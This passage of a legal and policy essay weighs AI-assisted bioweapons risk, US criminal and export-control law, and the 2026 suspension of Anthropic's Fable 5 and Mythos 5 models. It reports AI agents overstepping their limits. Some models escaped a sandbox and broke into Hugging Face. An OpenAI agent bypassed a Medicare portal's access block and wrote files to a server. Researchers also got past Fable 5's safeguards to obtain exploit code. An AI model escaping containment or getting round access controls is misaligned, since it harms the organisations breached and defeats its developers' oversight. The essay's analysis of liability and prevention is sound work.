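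This argument is weakest in its comparison with states. The Soviet factory had to produce a military weapon in quantity and to a standard, but a terrorist who wanted to start an epidemic, or just to frighten a country, might settle for much less. The anthrax letters also count against the claim about individuals, because the official finding is that one man made and sent them, though he worked in a military laboratory that had built up its own know-how over many years.

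### Skill put into words

The most direct reply is *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), in which Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue that safety assessments wrongly treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia author, sets out their reasoning. Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge that bears on a technical project and that people can't easily articulate, so it stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. They propose breaking the supposed mass of unspoken skill into separate abilities, each of which a model might be able to explain.

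Brent and McKelvey offer two kinds of evidence. The first is the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a large bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training, learned from the internet, solved unexpected problems as they arose, and kept notes meant to teach others. They assert that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. The second is a set of conversations with three AI models from 2024, which they judged to give accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from purchased DNA.

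Breivik is a good counterexample to the idea that difficult technical work requires an apprenticeship. But he made explosives, which, unlike biological agents, don't have to be kept alive, and Danzig's comparison of Aum's two programmes suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Bleek notes that Breivik's manifesto also recommended biological weapons, but no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. He may never have tried, so this is only weak evidence that they are harder to make than explosives.

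Nobody followed the models' guidance in a laboratory, so the conversations don't show whether a beginner could act on it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a beginner could. She would also say that Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a collection of tips.

OpenAI worked with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to write multiple-choice questions about things that supposedly only people with hands-on experience or personal contacts would know. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested scored above 63 percent, the cutoff for the top fifth of experts with doctorates, but none reached the 80 percent that experts achieved by consensus. Brent and McKelvey can fairly cite this as evidence that models have absorbed a good deal of practical laboratory knowledge. However, written questions can test only the part of a skill that can be put into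 writing.

On balance, the older argument is somewhat weaker than it was. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow human cells in eight weeks, and the claim that nobody can learn this from text was always too strong. The claim that a covert group would struggle to get every stage working together holds up better, because neither Breivik's bomb nor any chatbot test provides much evidence about it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) complained that researchers had no detailed account of how access to information turns into actual harm across the whole chain, and this is still largely true.

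RAND's leaders think even the physical obstacles are weakening. In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism*, Hiebert quotes McKelvey, RAND president Jason Matheny and others as writing that barriers such as access to the right laboratories "are falling apart". Many biologists would find that conclusion premature.

### What follows if AI helps with production

Lewis thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, while some sceptics think producing them is out of reach. Both views imply that the danger is low today, but they imply very different levels of danger if AI gets good at helping with production. The figures below are invented, and the attacker in each row starts with the same 0.9 percent chance of success.

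| Where the difficulty lies | Chance of making the weapon | Chance of then using it successfully | Overall chance if AI made production certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| In both | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| In production | 1% | 90% | 90% |

Perfect help with production would hardly matter if Lewis is right, but it would multiply the danger a hundredfold if production is the obstacle. So a sceptic who relies on the difficulty of production has to recheck that claim each time models improve. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is closest to the middle row, since she thinks every stage is hard.

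Lewis writes that no one has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car. This leaves out the anthrax letters, and the subway attack that killed people used a chemical weapon. His broader point doesn't depend on this list, but it does depend on AI not helping attackers use a weapon. Hailey Wingo, who works on verifying arms-control agreements, told Transformer that she worries about AI systems helping attackers plan a release, and thinks this could be a bigger near-term risk than designing a weapon. In the same article, David Manheim says that Aum never worked out how and where to release its sarin, and that better planning could have killed many more people. If so, these weapons are hard to use partly because attackers lack information.

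### Viruses designed by AI

Researchers have used AI to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. The work made news in 2025 and again in August 2026, when Lewis noted that it had led to more calls for international agreements. Some of the viruses differ enough from known strains that they might qualify as new species, according to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*.

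War on the Rocks describes a Stanford team that trained a specialised model on viral genomes after removing every virus that infects humans or other complex organisms. Only about 5 percent of the model's designs were viable, and all of those were at least 92 percent identical to an existing virus. Turning a design into a living virus also took a lot of manual work. This is real evidence that AI can write a working genome, but weak evidence about human viruses, since the team excluded them from the training data.

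The article takes a position between the two camps. It argues from these results that AI helps moderately skilled people alter known viruses, but can't invent one from nothing or replace materials, laboratories and trained people. The main change is that researchers waste less work. In the related task of designing proteins that stick to a chosen target, about one design in 1,000 worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. To get ten working designs, a team would have had to test about 10,000 in 2022, but only about 20 in 2025. A project that was once hopeless for a small group becomes feasible, although nobody has shown that success rates for whole viruses will rise as fast.

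The article estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the skills to produce a virus, though the difficulty varies enormously from one virus to another. Almost 20 years ago its author, then a 19-year-old intern, grew a live human virus from a DNA sample within a few weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the view that production is out of reach even for states, at least for known viruses. It also shifts the concern from a lone amateur using a chatbot to a skilled technician with a grudge.

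The most important design tools are specialised programs that cost far less to build than a frontier model, so the article concludes that slowing frontier models would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. That conclusion may not hold for long. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to put biological questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised programs and explain the results in plain language. A technician would still need the physical ingredients, most of which laboratories all over the world use routinely. Synthetic DNA is the exception, since an order for it can reveal which virus the buyer has in mind, and the article calls it the clearest point to intervene.

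## What criminal law covers: attackers, suppliers and model developers

A technician who orders such ingredients to build a weapon has probably committed a federal crime before they arrive. American criminal law applies long before an attack. Sceptics such as Perault are right that it makes no exception for people who use AI. But the law is much less likely to apply to whoever supplied the technician's knowledge, because nearly every relevant statute punishes only people who knew or intended what would follow.

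### Crimes that begin before an attack

The United States has these laws partly because a treaty requires them. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member state to take any necessary measures "to prohibit and prevent" the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons on its territory. The Senate approved the treaty in 1974, but Congress did not pass a criminal statute to implement it until 1990, according to the notes to the biological-weapons chapter of the U.S. Code. A state that only made such weapons a crime would at most have met its duty to prohibit them, not its duty to prevent them. But the treaty lets each state judge which measures are necessary, so it does not clearly require states to regulate AI developers.

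The main federal offences are all in Title 18 of the code.

| Section | Forbidden act | Mental element | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175(a) | Making, acquiring or keeping a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or helping a foreign state or an organisation to do so | Knowledge, and a purpose that is not peaceful | Life in prison |
| 175(b) | Possessing a type or quantity of agent, toxin or delivery system that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knowledge | 10 years |
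| 175b(a) | Possessing a select agent (a pathogen or toxin on a federal list) as a "restricted person", such as a convicted felon or a fugitive | Knowledge | 10 years |
| 175b(b), (c) | Possessing a select agent without registration, or transferring one to an unregistered person | Knowledge; for a transfer, reasonable cause to believe that the recipient is unregistered is enough | 5 years |
| 175c | Making, acquiring, possessing or using the smallpox virus | Knowledge | Life in prison (minimum 25 years) |
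| 229 | Making, acquiring, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or helping anyone to do so | Knowledge; the owner's purpose helps decide whether a chemical is a weapon | Any term of years; death if someone dies |
| 2332a | Using a weapon of mass destruction, or threatening, attempting or conspiring to use one | None stated for use; intent for attempt and conspiracy | Life in prison; death if someone dies |
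| 842(p) | Teaching or distributing information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends to | 20 years |
| 2339A | Giving money, materials, training or expert advice for listed crimes, including those in 175, 229 and 2332a | Knowledge or intent that the help is for such a crime | 15 years; life if someone dies |
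| 1030 | Entering a computer without authorisation and taking information, or damaging a computer | Intent to enter, or intent to damage | From 1 year for simple access to life for deliberate damage that kills |

Under section 175(a), prosecutors must prove that the defendant wanted the agent for something other than a peaceful purpose, but not that the defendant planned an attack. Section 175(b) makes it a crime to knowingly hold an agent of a type or in a quantity that research, medicine or another peaceful purpose would not justify, and prosecutors do not have to prove what the defendant wanted it for. In 2004, the Congressional Research Service described this as a broader prohibition than the one in section 175(a).

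Both offences apply to pathogens that AI has helped to design. The definition in the U.S. Code covers any microorganism, and any natural, bioengineered or synthesised component of one, that can cause death or disease, even if the organism is new. The offences in U.S. Code section 175b are narrower because they depend on a list of known agents, which a new virus might not match.

Congress did try to anticipate genetic engineering in the case of smallpox. Section 175c bans private possession for any purpose, and its definition of smallpox includes any derivative of the main form of the virus that shares more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. The U.S. Department of Justice advised in *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) that the ban excludes natural relatives such as cowpox but covers viruses engineered from smallpox. Congress could be this strict because, as it found in 2004,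 no private person has a legitimate reason to hold the virus. That reasoning would be hard to extend to general-purpose AI models, which have legitimate private uses.

Most poisonous chemicals also have too many legitimate uses for an outright ban. Under CounselStack's *Definitions*, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. If two farmers owned identical drums of pesticide and only one meant to poison somebody, only that farmer would be committing a crime. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited activities* section (229) also punishes anyone who knowingly assists or induces another person "in any way" to break that law. The equivalent provision in section 175, on biological weapons, covers only help to a foreign state or an organisation. To charge someone who helped a lone biological attacker, a prosecutor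 would have to use more general laws on aiding or material support.

The code also lets the government act without convicting anyone. Officials can get a warrant to seize a biological agent that has no apparent peaceful justification, and in an emergency they can seize and destroy it without one. They can also ask a civil court for an injunction against even preparing a biological weapon. These powers work only if someone notices the preparations. They are still among the best evidence that existing law can prevent attacks as well as punish them, though sceptics seldom mention these powers.

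### Attempt, conspiracy and aiding

Three general doctrines extend these offences to people who have not finished a crime or did not commit it themselves. A person attempts a crime if he intends it and takes a substantial step towards it. Two or more people conspire if they agree to commit a crime, and under many statutes at least one of them must also act on the agreement. A person who aids a crime, wanting it to succeed, faces the same punishment as the person who commits it.

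Chatbots may weaken conspiracy law even if the law itself doesn't change. Conspiracy needs at least two people, so a lone user can't conspire with a chatbot. In the past, someone who wanted a weapon but lacked the skill had to recruit a person who had it, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Recruiting exposed both of them to a conspiracy charge early and gave the police a possible informant. If a model takes the recruit's place, the police have to wait until the user takes a substantial step. How much this matters depends on how often AI can replace a skilled accomplice. Active Site's laboratory trial suggests that in mid-2025 it usually could not, but the models have improved since.

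### Four people

Much of the disagreement over whether the law "covers" AI misuse disappears once one asks which person it covers.

| Person | Likely offence | Main obstacle to a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| A user who asks a model for help with a weapon and does nothing more | Usually none, unless he also makes a threat or has accomplices | A question is rarely a substantial step |
| A user who begins to acquire materials | Attempt under 175(a) or 229, with penalties up to life; also 175(b) or 175b once he holds an agent | Proof of purpose, which his chat records may supply |
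| A developer whose model helped without its knowledge | Usually none | Nobody at the company knew of the plan or wanted it to succeed |
| A publisher of open weights | Usually none | The publisher does not know who uses the model or for what |

There is a good reason the first user goes unpunished. Novelists, students and worried parents ask about poisons, and a law against asking would catch far more of them than terrorists. Section 842(p) punishes people for teaching but not for learning. British law goes further by making it a crime, under the Terrorism Act 2000, to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse, with a sentence of up to 15 years in prison. An American version would probably face a strong constitutional challenge.

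The second user is in serious legal trouble, and AI may make it easier to convict him. A man who buys a common chemical can say he wanted it for his garden, but that is much harder to believe if he spent the previous month asking a chatbot how to poison a crowd. The sceptics' claim is largely right for these two people, because criminal law applies only once someone acts, and the penalties are then severe.

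### What developers would have to know

The acts of a developer or publisher may fit the wording of the statutes quite well. Section 2339A of the U.S. Code, *Providing material support to terrorists*, counts training and expert advice as material support. FindLaw's *Providing material support to terrorists* defines training as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge, and expert advice as advice based on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. A model that guided someone through weeks of laboratory work, as Amodei fears, would be doing something very similar. But the offence applies only to a person who knows or intends that the help is for a listed crime, and a company that serves millions of strangers normally has no such knowledge.

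Congress faced a similar question in the 1990s, when it asked whether existing law could deal with bomb recipes on the internet. The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) examined how far conspiracy, solicitation and aiding already applied to people who published such recipes, and supported a new offence. Congress created one, section 842(p), in 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the offender must either intend the information to serve a federal crime of violence or know that the recipient intends to use it for one. Prosecutors seem to bring few such cases. TRAC, which compiles federal court data, counts 12 convictions in fiscal year 2026 under the whole of section 842, which also covers offences such as selling explosives without a licence.

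The Supreme Court explained how much a supplier must do to count as an accomplice in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had only offered the group the same services as everyone else and failed to stop it from using them. This was a civil suit, but the Court drew on principles that criminal law shares, and a prosecutor must meet a higher standard of proof than a plaintiff.

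A developer can compare itself to Twitter, since its model is also open to all, but the comparison is imperfect. The justices stressed how passive the platforms had been, and a model that coaches its user is far less passive. They also left open the possibility that selling sufficiently dangerous goods to a terrorist group could amount to aiding an attack. Even so, somebody at the company would have to be at fault, and a prosecutor could not prove fault by showing how helpful the model was.

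*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the best precedent for holding a publisher responsible. Paladin sold a manual for contract killers, and a man who murdered three people in Maryland in 1993 had followed its advice. A federal appeals court let the victims' relatives sue, holding that the First Amendment did not protect the book. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of that argument, that it intended criminals to use the manual and knew that they would. An AI company is unlikely to concede this, and its safeguards would be evidence that it had no such intent.

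Free speech protections also limit how far Congress could go in removing the requirement of intent. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish the advocacy of crime only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Courts give step-by-step instructions less protection than advocacy, as the Paladin case shows. However, a law against publishing dangerous information regardless of intent would cover microbiology textbooks, and judges would probably strike it down or read it narrowly. Lawyers disagree about how far model weights and answers count as speech. Congress would have more room to regulate if they do not, or if a court treated a rule on testing as product safety regulation.

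Because liability under sections 842(p) and 2339A can depend on what a company knows, monitoring conversations can increase its legal risk. If an employee reads a transcript in which a customer is planning an attack and lets the customer continue, the company comes much closer to committing a crime. A publisher of open weights can't see any conversations, so it never runs this risk. Courts do treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only when someone believes that a crime is very likely and takes steps to avoid learning of it. Publishing a model with a general awareness that some stranger may abuse it falls well short of that standard. Monitoring is still safer for the public, and a company that cuts the customer off faces little legal risk, but criminal law does nothing to encourage companies to monitor.

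Proponents of new rules mostly want developers to have duties to test models and maintain safeguards, with any breach being an offence or a civil wrong in itself. Few want to imprison engineers for a stranger's crime. Section 175b is a partial precedent. A laboratory that transfers a select agent is guilty if it merely had reasonable cause to believe that the recipient was unregistered, so it has to check. Congress could write that rule because a vial has one recipient and registration is easy to verify. Chatbot customers have no comparable registration, and people who download an open model may be anonymous.

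### Prosecutions in practice

Many routine prosecutions under the biological-weapons laws involve ricin, a poison from castor beans. In 2020 Pascale Ferrier mailed homemade ricin from Canada to President Trump and eight Texas officials. She pleaded guilty to biological-weapons charges and agreed to a sentence of 262 months, nearly 22 years, according to The BayNet's *Foreign National Pleads Guilty To Mailing Ricin To President Trump In 2020*. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists two other cases with shorter sentences. Roger Von Bergendorff received three and a half years after a search of his Las Vegas hotel room turned up ricin, and Jeff Levenderis received six years for having ricin in a coffee can.

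These convictions show that prosecutors can use the statutes, but at least two of them depended on luck. Von Bergendorff had already gone to hospital with breathing problems. Levenderis had made his ricin ten years before anyone found it in a house he had lost to foreclosure. Border officers stopped Ferrier only after she had posted her letters. Three cases can't show how often the police catch people earlier, but they suggest that a patient person can make a small amount of toxin at home without anyone noticing.

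In May 2025, Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. EIN Presswire's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges* reproduces the Justice Department's statement that Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research explosions. The department charged Daniel Park, who allegedly shared Bartkus's extremist views, with providing material support by shipping him large quantities of an explosive ingredient. Park died in custody that June, so the charge never went to trial.

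The case fits the four-person table closely. Bartkus was dead, and prosecutors charged the man who had allegedly supplied materials and spent two weeks with him, whose knowledge they thought they could prove. The published account contains no accusation against the chatbot's developer. It also doesn't show that the chatbot gave Bartkus any information he could not have found elsewhere, or that he would have failed without it.

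Other toxin cases still arise with no apparent help from AI. In 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Brandon Baxter of Cleveland, who had a terrorism conviction from a 2012 plot to bomb a bridge, on charges that included possessing a biological toxin as a restricted person. WHIO-TV's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026) mentions no chatbot. Possessing a listed toxin is itself a crime for someone with Baxter's record. It was not a crime in the early 1990s, and the law changed partly because of another man from Ohio.

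### Plague by post

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail. He inspected wells and tanks for an Ohio food-testing laboratory and had belonged to Aryan Nations, a white-supremacist group. His employer said he had used its certification without permission to obtain $300 worth of the bacteria, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. The American Type Culture Collection in Maryland, then the world's largest store of microorganisms, mailed him the samples.

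According to the Los Angeles Times' *Citizen Scientists Attract Attention of Authorities*, Harris called a few days later to ask where his order was, and the employee who answered grew suspicious and alerted the authorities. The bacteria arrived, and federal agents came the next day. Three vials were in the glove compartment of his car.

He said he needed the bacteria for a book on defending against germ warfare. In 1995, Section 175 forbade possession only for use as a weapon, and nobody needed a licence to own plague. Prosecutors therefore relied on the false statements in his order. The Washington Post's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case* reported that in April 1997 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud, received 18 months' probation and was ordered to stop saying he worked for the CIA. In 1998 the FBI arrested him again over what it believed was anthrax. It was a harmless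 vaccine strain, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Case Accusations Against 2 Men Dropped* reported that prosecutors dropped the new charges but accused him of violating his probation.

Congress responded to the first arrest within a year, with a 1996 law that ordered the health department to regulate transfers of the most dangerous agents (Federal Select Agent Program, *Bioterrorism*). The law also added attempts, threats and conspiracies to section 175. But its transfer rules applied only to people who sent or received an agent, not to everyone who already had one. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress made it a crime to hold an agent without a peaceful justification and barred restricted persons from possessing select agents. A 2002 law then required registration for possession as well. The final regulations (Federal Register, 2005) took effect in April 2005, ten years after Harris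 placed his order.

This history gives both sides some support. The 1995 case exposed a gap, nobody was hurt, and Congress closed the gap with a narrow rule, so sceptics can reasonably say that their principle worked. That claim is less convincing for 2001, because Congress dealt with possession only after the anthrax letters had begun to kill people, though a registration rule might not have stopped an authorised researcher such as Ivins. The first gap might also have come to light through an outbreak if Harris had been more patient or better at lying.

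A small drafting error can defeat even a carefully amended statute. In 2018 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge of possessing ricin without registration because the statute cited sections of the regulations that did not list ricin. A lawyer could have found the mistake by checking the cross-references, but nobody in government seems to have done so in time. Congress rewrote the reference in July 2019.

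The select-agent rules also weaken the contrast between "existing law" and "new regulation". They impose preventive duties on laboratories and suppliers, most of which have never harmed anyone. Congress introduced them because fraud charges seemed a plainly inadequate response to a man who had plague bacteria in his car. A sceptic who says that existing law already covers bioweapons is therefore relying partly on rules passed by legislators who thought the criminal law of their day was not enough.

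### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Prosecutors face a harder problem with several intrusions in 2026 that no person had ordered. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) says the models did so without direct human instruction. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests.

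The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (section 1030) would almost certainly apply if a person had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists unauthorised access, compromised credentials, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and the retrieval of data. Above the Law reports that Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it first noticed the intrusion. But a court can't convict a model, and section 1030 requires someone to enter a computer intentionally.

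A prosecutor would therefore have to look for intent among OpenAI's staff. OpenAI says its staff meant the models to work inside the test environment and did not send them to Hugging Face. Any employee who saw the break-in and let it continue would be in a different position. American companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit at work, and eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* says OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in. That rule doesn't obviously extend to software. Alston & Bird (2026) likewise considers the question clear for a human who knowingly exploits a flaw and harder for an autonomous agent.

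The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the government was not charging OpenAI. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that disabled thousands of computers, and describes both as experiments that escaped the lab. Robert Morris was convicted under the same act, although he had not meant to do damage. The appeals court held that intending to enter other people's computers without permission was enough, and he had built the worm to do that. OpenAI's staff apparently had no such intention, so the precedent helps a prosecutor less than the comparison suggests. It would help more if evidence emerged that they expected the models to get out.

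Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that his company would not take legal action for now, but he wanted the law changed to deal with such intrusions. His choice does not bind federal prosecutors. Lawyers see a similar problem in Britain, where Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) finds it less clear how the computer-misuse offences apply to an agent. Mishcon de Reya suggests that the law lacks an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause serious harm online. Such an offence would let prosecutors investigate whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions, without having to prove intent where there was none.

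The Australian case is even further from ordinary hacking. On 18 June, in an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to find information about public spending on medicines. When the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, blocked its access to some of the data, the agent bypassed the block. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but apparently no patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) also reports OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend".

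Australia's government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. Australian law makes it easier than American law to blame a company as a whole, because a court can find fault in a corporate culture that tolerated breaches. But an employee, officer or legal agent of the company must still have committed the act, and an AI agent is probably not a legal agent. On the public facts, neither country looks likely to convict anyone for the access itself.

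OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by an email to a public mailbox. The company said it had needed the time to validate the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay unacceptable. Hacking laws do not cover a late warning, so the delay was illegal only if OpenAI had a duty to report the intrusion. Such a duty is the kind of preventive rule in dispute.

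The excuse that nobody expected such behaviour will become less credible. OpenAI could not have learned from the July intrusion at Hugging Face before the Medicare intrusion in June. By late September, however, it had disclosed six more instances of misbehaving agents, and a developer that now ran similar tests with the same precautions would be taking a known risk. Taking that risk still would not amount to intending to enter someone's computer, but it could be enough for manslaughter if an agent caused deaths, because that crime can rest on recklessness or gross negligence. In 2020 the Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its poorly maintained equipment started a wildfire, though nobody at the company had intended to start one.

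## What export-control law covers, and its first known use against AI models

Export-control law depends much less than criminal law on proof of what a developer knew or intended. It requires companies to get permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how to foreign countries or people. A company that sends them without permission can owe a civil penalty even if it meant no harm, though criminal punishment requires a wilful violation. In June 2026 the US government used this law to force two AI models offline worldwide within hours.

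### What needs a licence

The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

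The U.S. Commerce Department's list of controlled items includes dangerous pathogens and toxins, some of the equipment for growing and handling them, and related "technology", which the rules define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a listed item. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, give the example of proprietary information about how to produce the Nipah virus or ricin. Sharing such information by email or in conversation can therefore be an export.

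An item that is not on the list still needs a licence if the exporter knows that it is for a biological or chemical weapon. Americans also need permission to provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons anywhere in the world. These end-use controls apply inside the United States too, but they depend on what a person knows, so they have much the same weakness as the criminal statutes when a developer doesn't know what its customers are planning.

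If someone releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. For example, an American who explains a controlled process to a Canadian in a Manhattan office has exported it to Canada. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

The State Department runs a stricter system for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. It covers biological agents designed or modified for military purposes, and almost any transfer of the related technical data to a foreign person needs permission.

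Both systems exempt information that is already public. The Commerce rules also exempt fundamental research, which broadly means research that scientists intend to publish. Without these exemptions, a professor might need a licence to teach microbiology to a class with foreign students. A company's secret methods and confidential test results generally aren't exempt.

BIS normally announces new controls publicly, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to get a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It doesn't publish them, and they often precede a broader public rule.

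### When a model supplies the know-how

Bloomfield and colleagues think a developer could be responsible for an unlicensed export under Commerce Department rules if its chatbot gave a foreign user controlled biological information, such as useful instructions for making a listed toxin.

| Who receives the answer | Is it an export? | Does the developer need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A US citizen or permanent resident in the United States | No | No |
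| A Canadian in New York | Yes, a deemed export to Canada | Often not, because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, 43 members that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons |
| A citizen of a country outside that group | Yes | Probably, unless an exception applies |
| Anyone, if the answer only repeats published information | No controlled technology is involved | No |

The exemption in the last row could be broad. If Ball is right that models add no new science, most of their answers fall outside export control, however much they help a beginner. The sceptics' two claims therefore conflict here, because the less a model adds to published knowledge, the fewer of its answers this part of existing law covers.

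Bloomfield and colleagues reply that models can combine public sources into something no single source contains, which may be new controlled information. That is plausible for an original method, but less so when a model acts as a tutor, since all the information may still be public. A model could greatly help a novice this way without exporting anything the law controls.

Even so, the threat of penalties gives developers a reason to find out what their models can do and to block dangerous answers. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this an advantage of the law.

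### Testing that may itself need a licence

Many of the best specialists who test models for dangerous biological abilities are foreign. A British employee who reads an American evaluator's report on such a test, or a Canadian who works with the model's answers, may be receiving controlled technology or technical data. One round of tests can therefore require several permissions from two departments.

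The Commerce rules are fairly lenient towards people from Australia Group countries. The military rules have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these do not cover controlled information about biological agents. A first licence can take a month or more, but companies often want to finish their tests within weeks. A company can wait for the licence, use only American testers, or risk breaking the law.

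Americans who do the tests also can't be sure whether getting a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for a weapon counts as helping to design one. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, but BIS had not said so when they wrote in December 2025. They want both departments to issue guidance and create narrow exemptions for approved testers.

OpenAI made a similar complaint to the White House that October, listing export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asking for a general authorisation. OpenAI would benefit from needing fewer licences, but it is not the only source of evidence for the problem. However, Bloomfield and colleagues cite no evaluator whom the government has penalised, and both departments can already grant permissions that last several years and cover repeated transfers. The burden is probably heaviest for small testing organisations,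 which are less able to plan that far ahead or pay for legal advice.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

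Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy seen by Bloomberg News, reports that Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could access the two models. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order applied to the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users'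 nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the weakness enabled "the operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws.

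Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same demonstration code, even its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the marginal risk from this weakness was close to zero. But Anthropic ran the tests itself when its most valuable product was at stake, and the government never published its own assessment.

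The government may also have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody in government raised this with the company.

Some people suspected that a grudge was behind the order. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and the Pentagon had then declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Ball as saying that he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness, but that it was "simply cartoonish". Others thought that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. *US lifts restrictions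 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, though this was a request rather than an order.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and tell the government about malicious activity.

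Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, particularly those from programmers.

### Is using a model an export?

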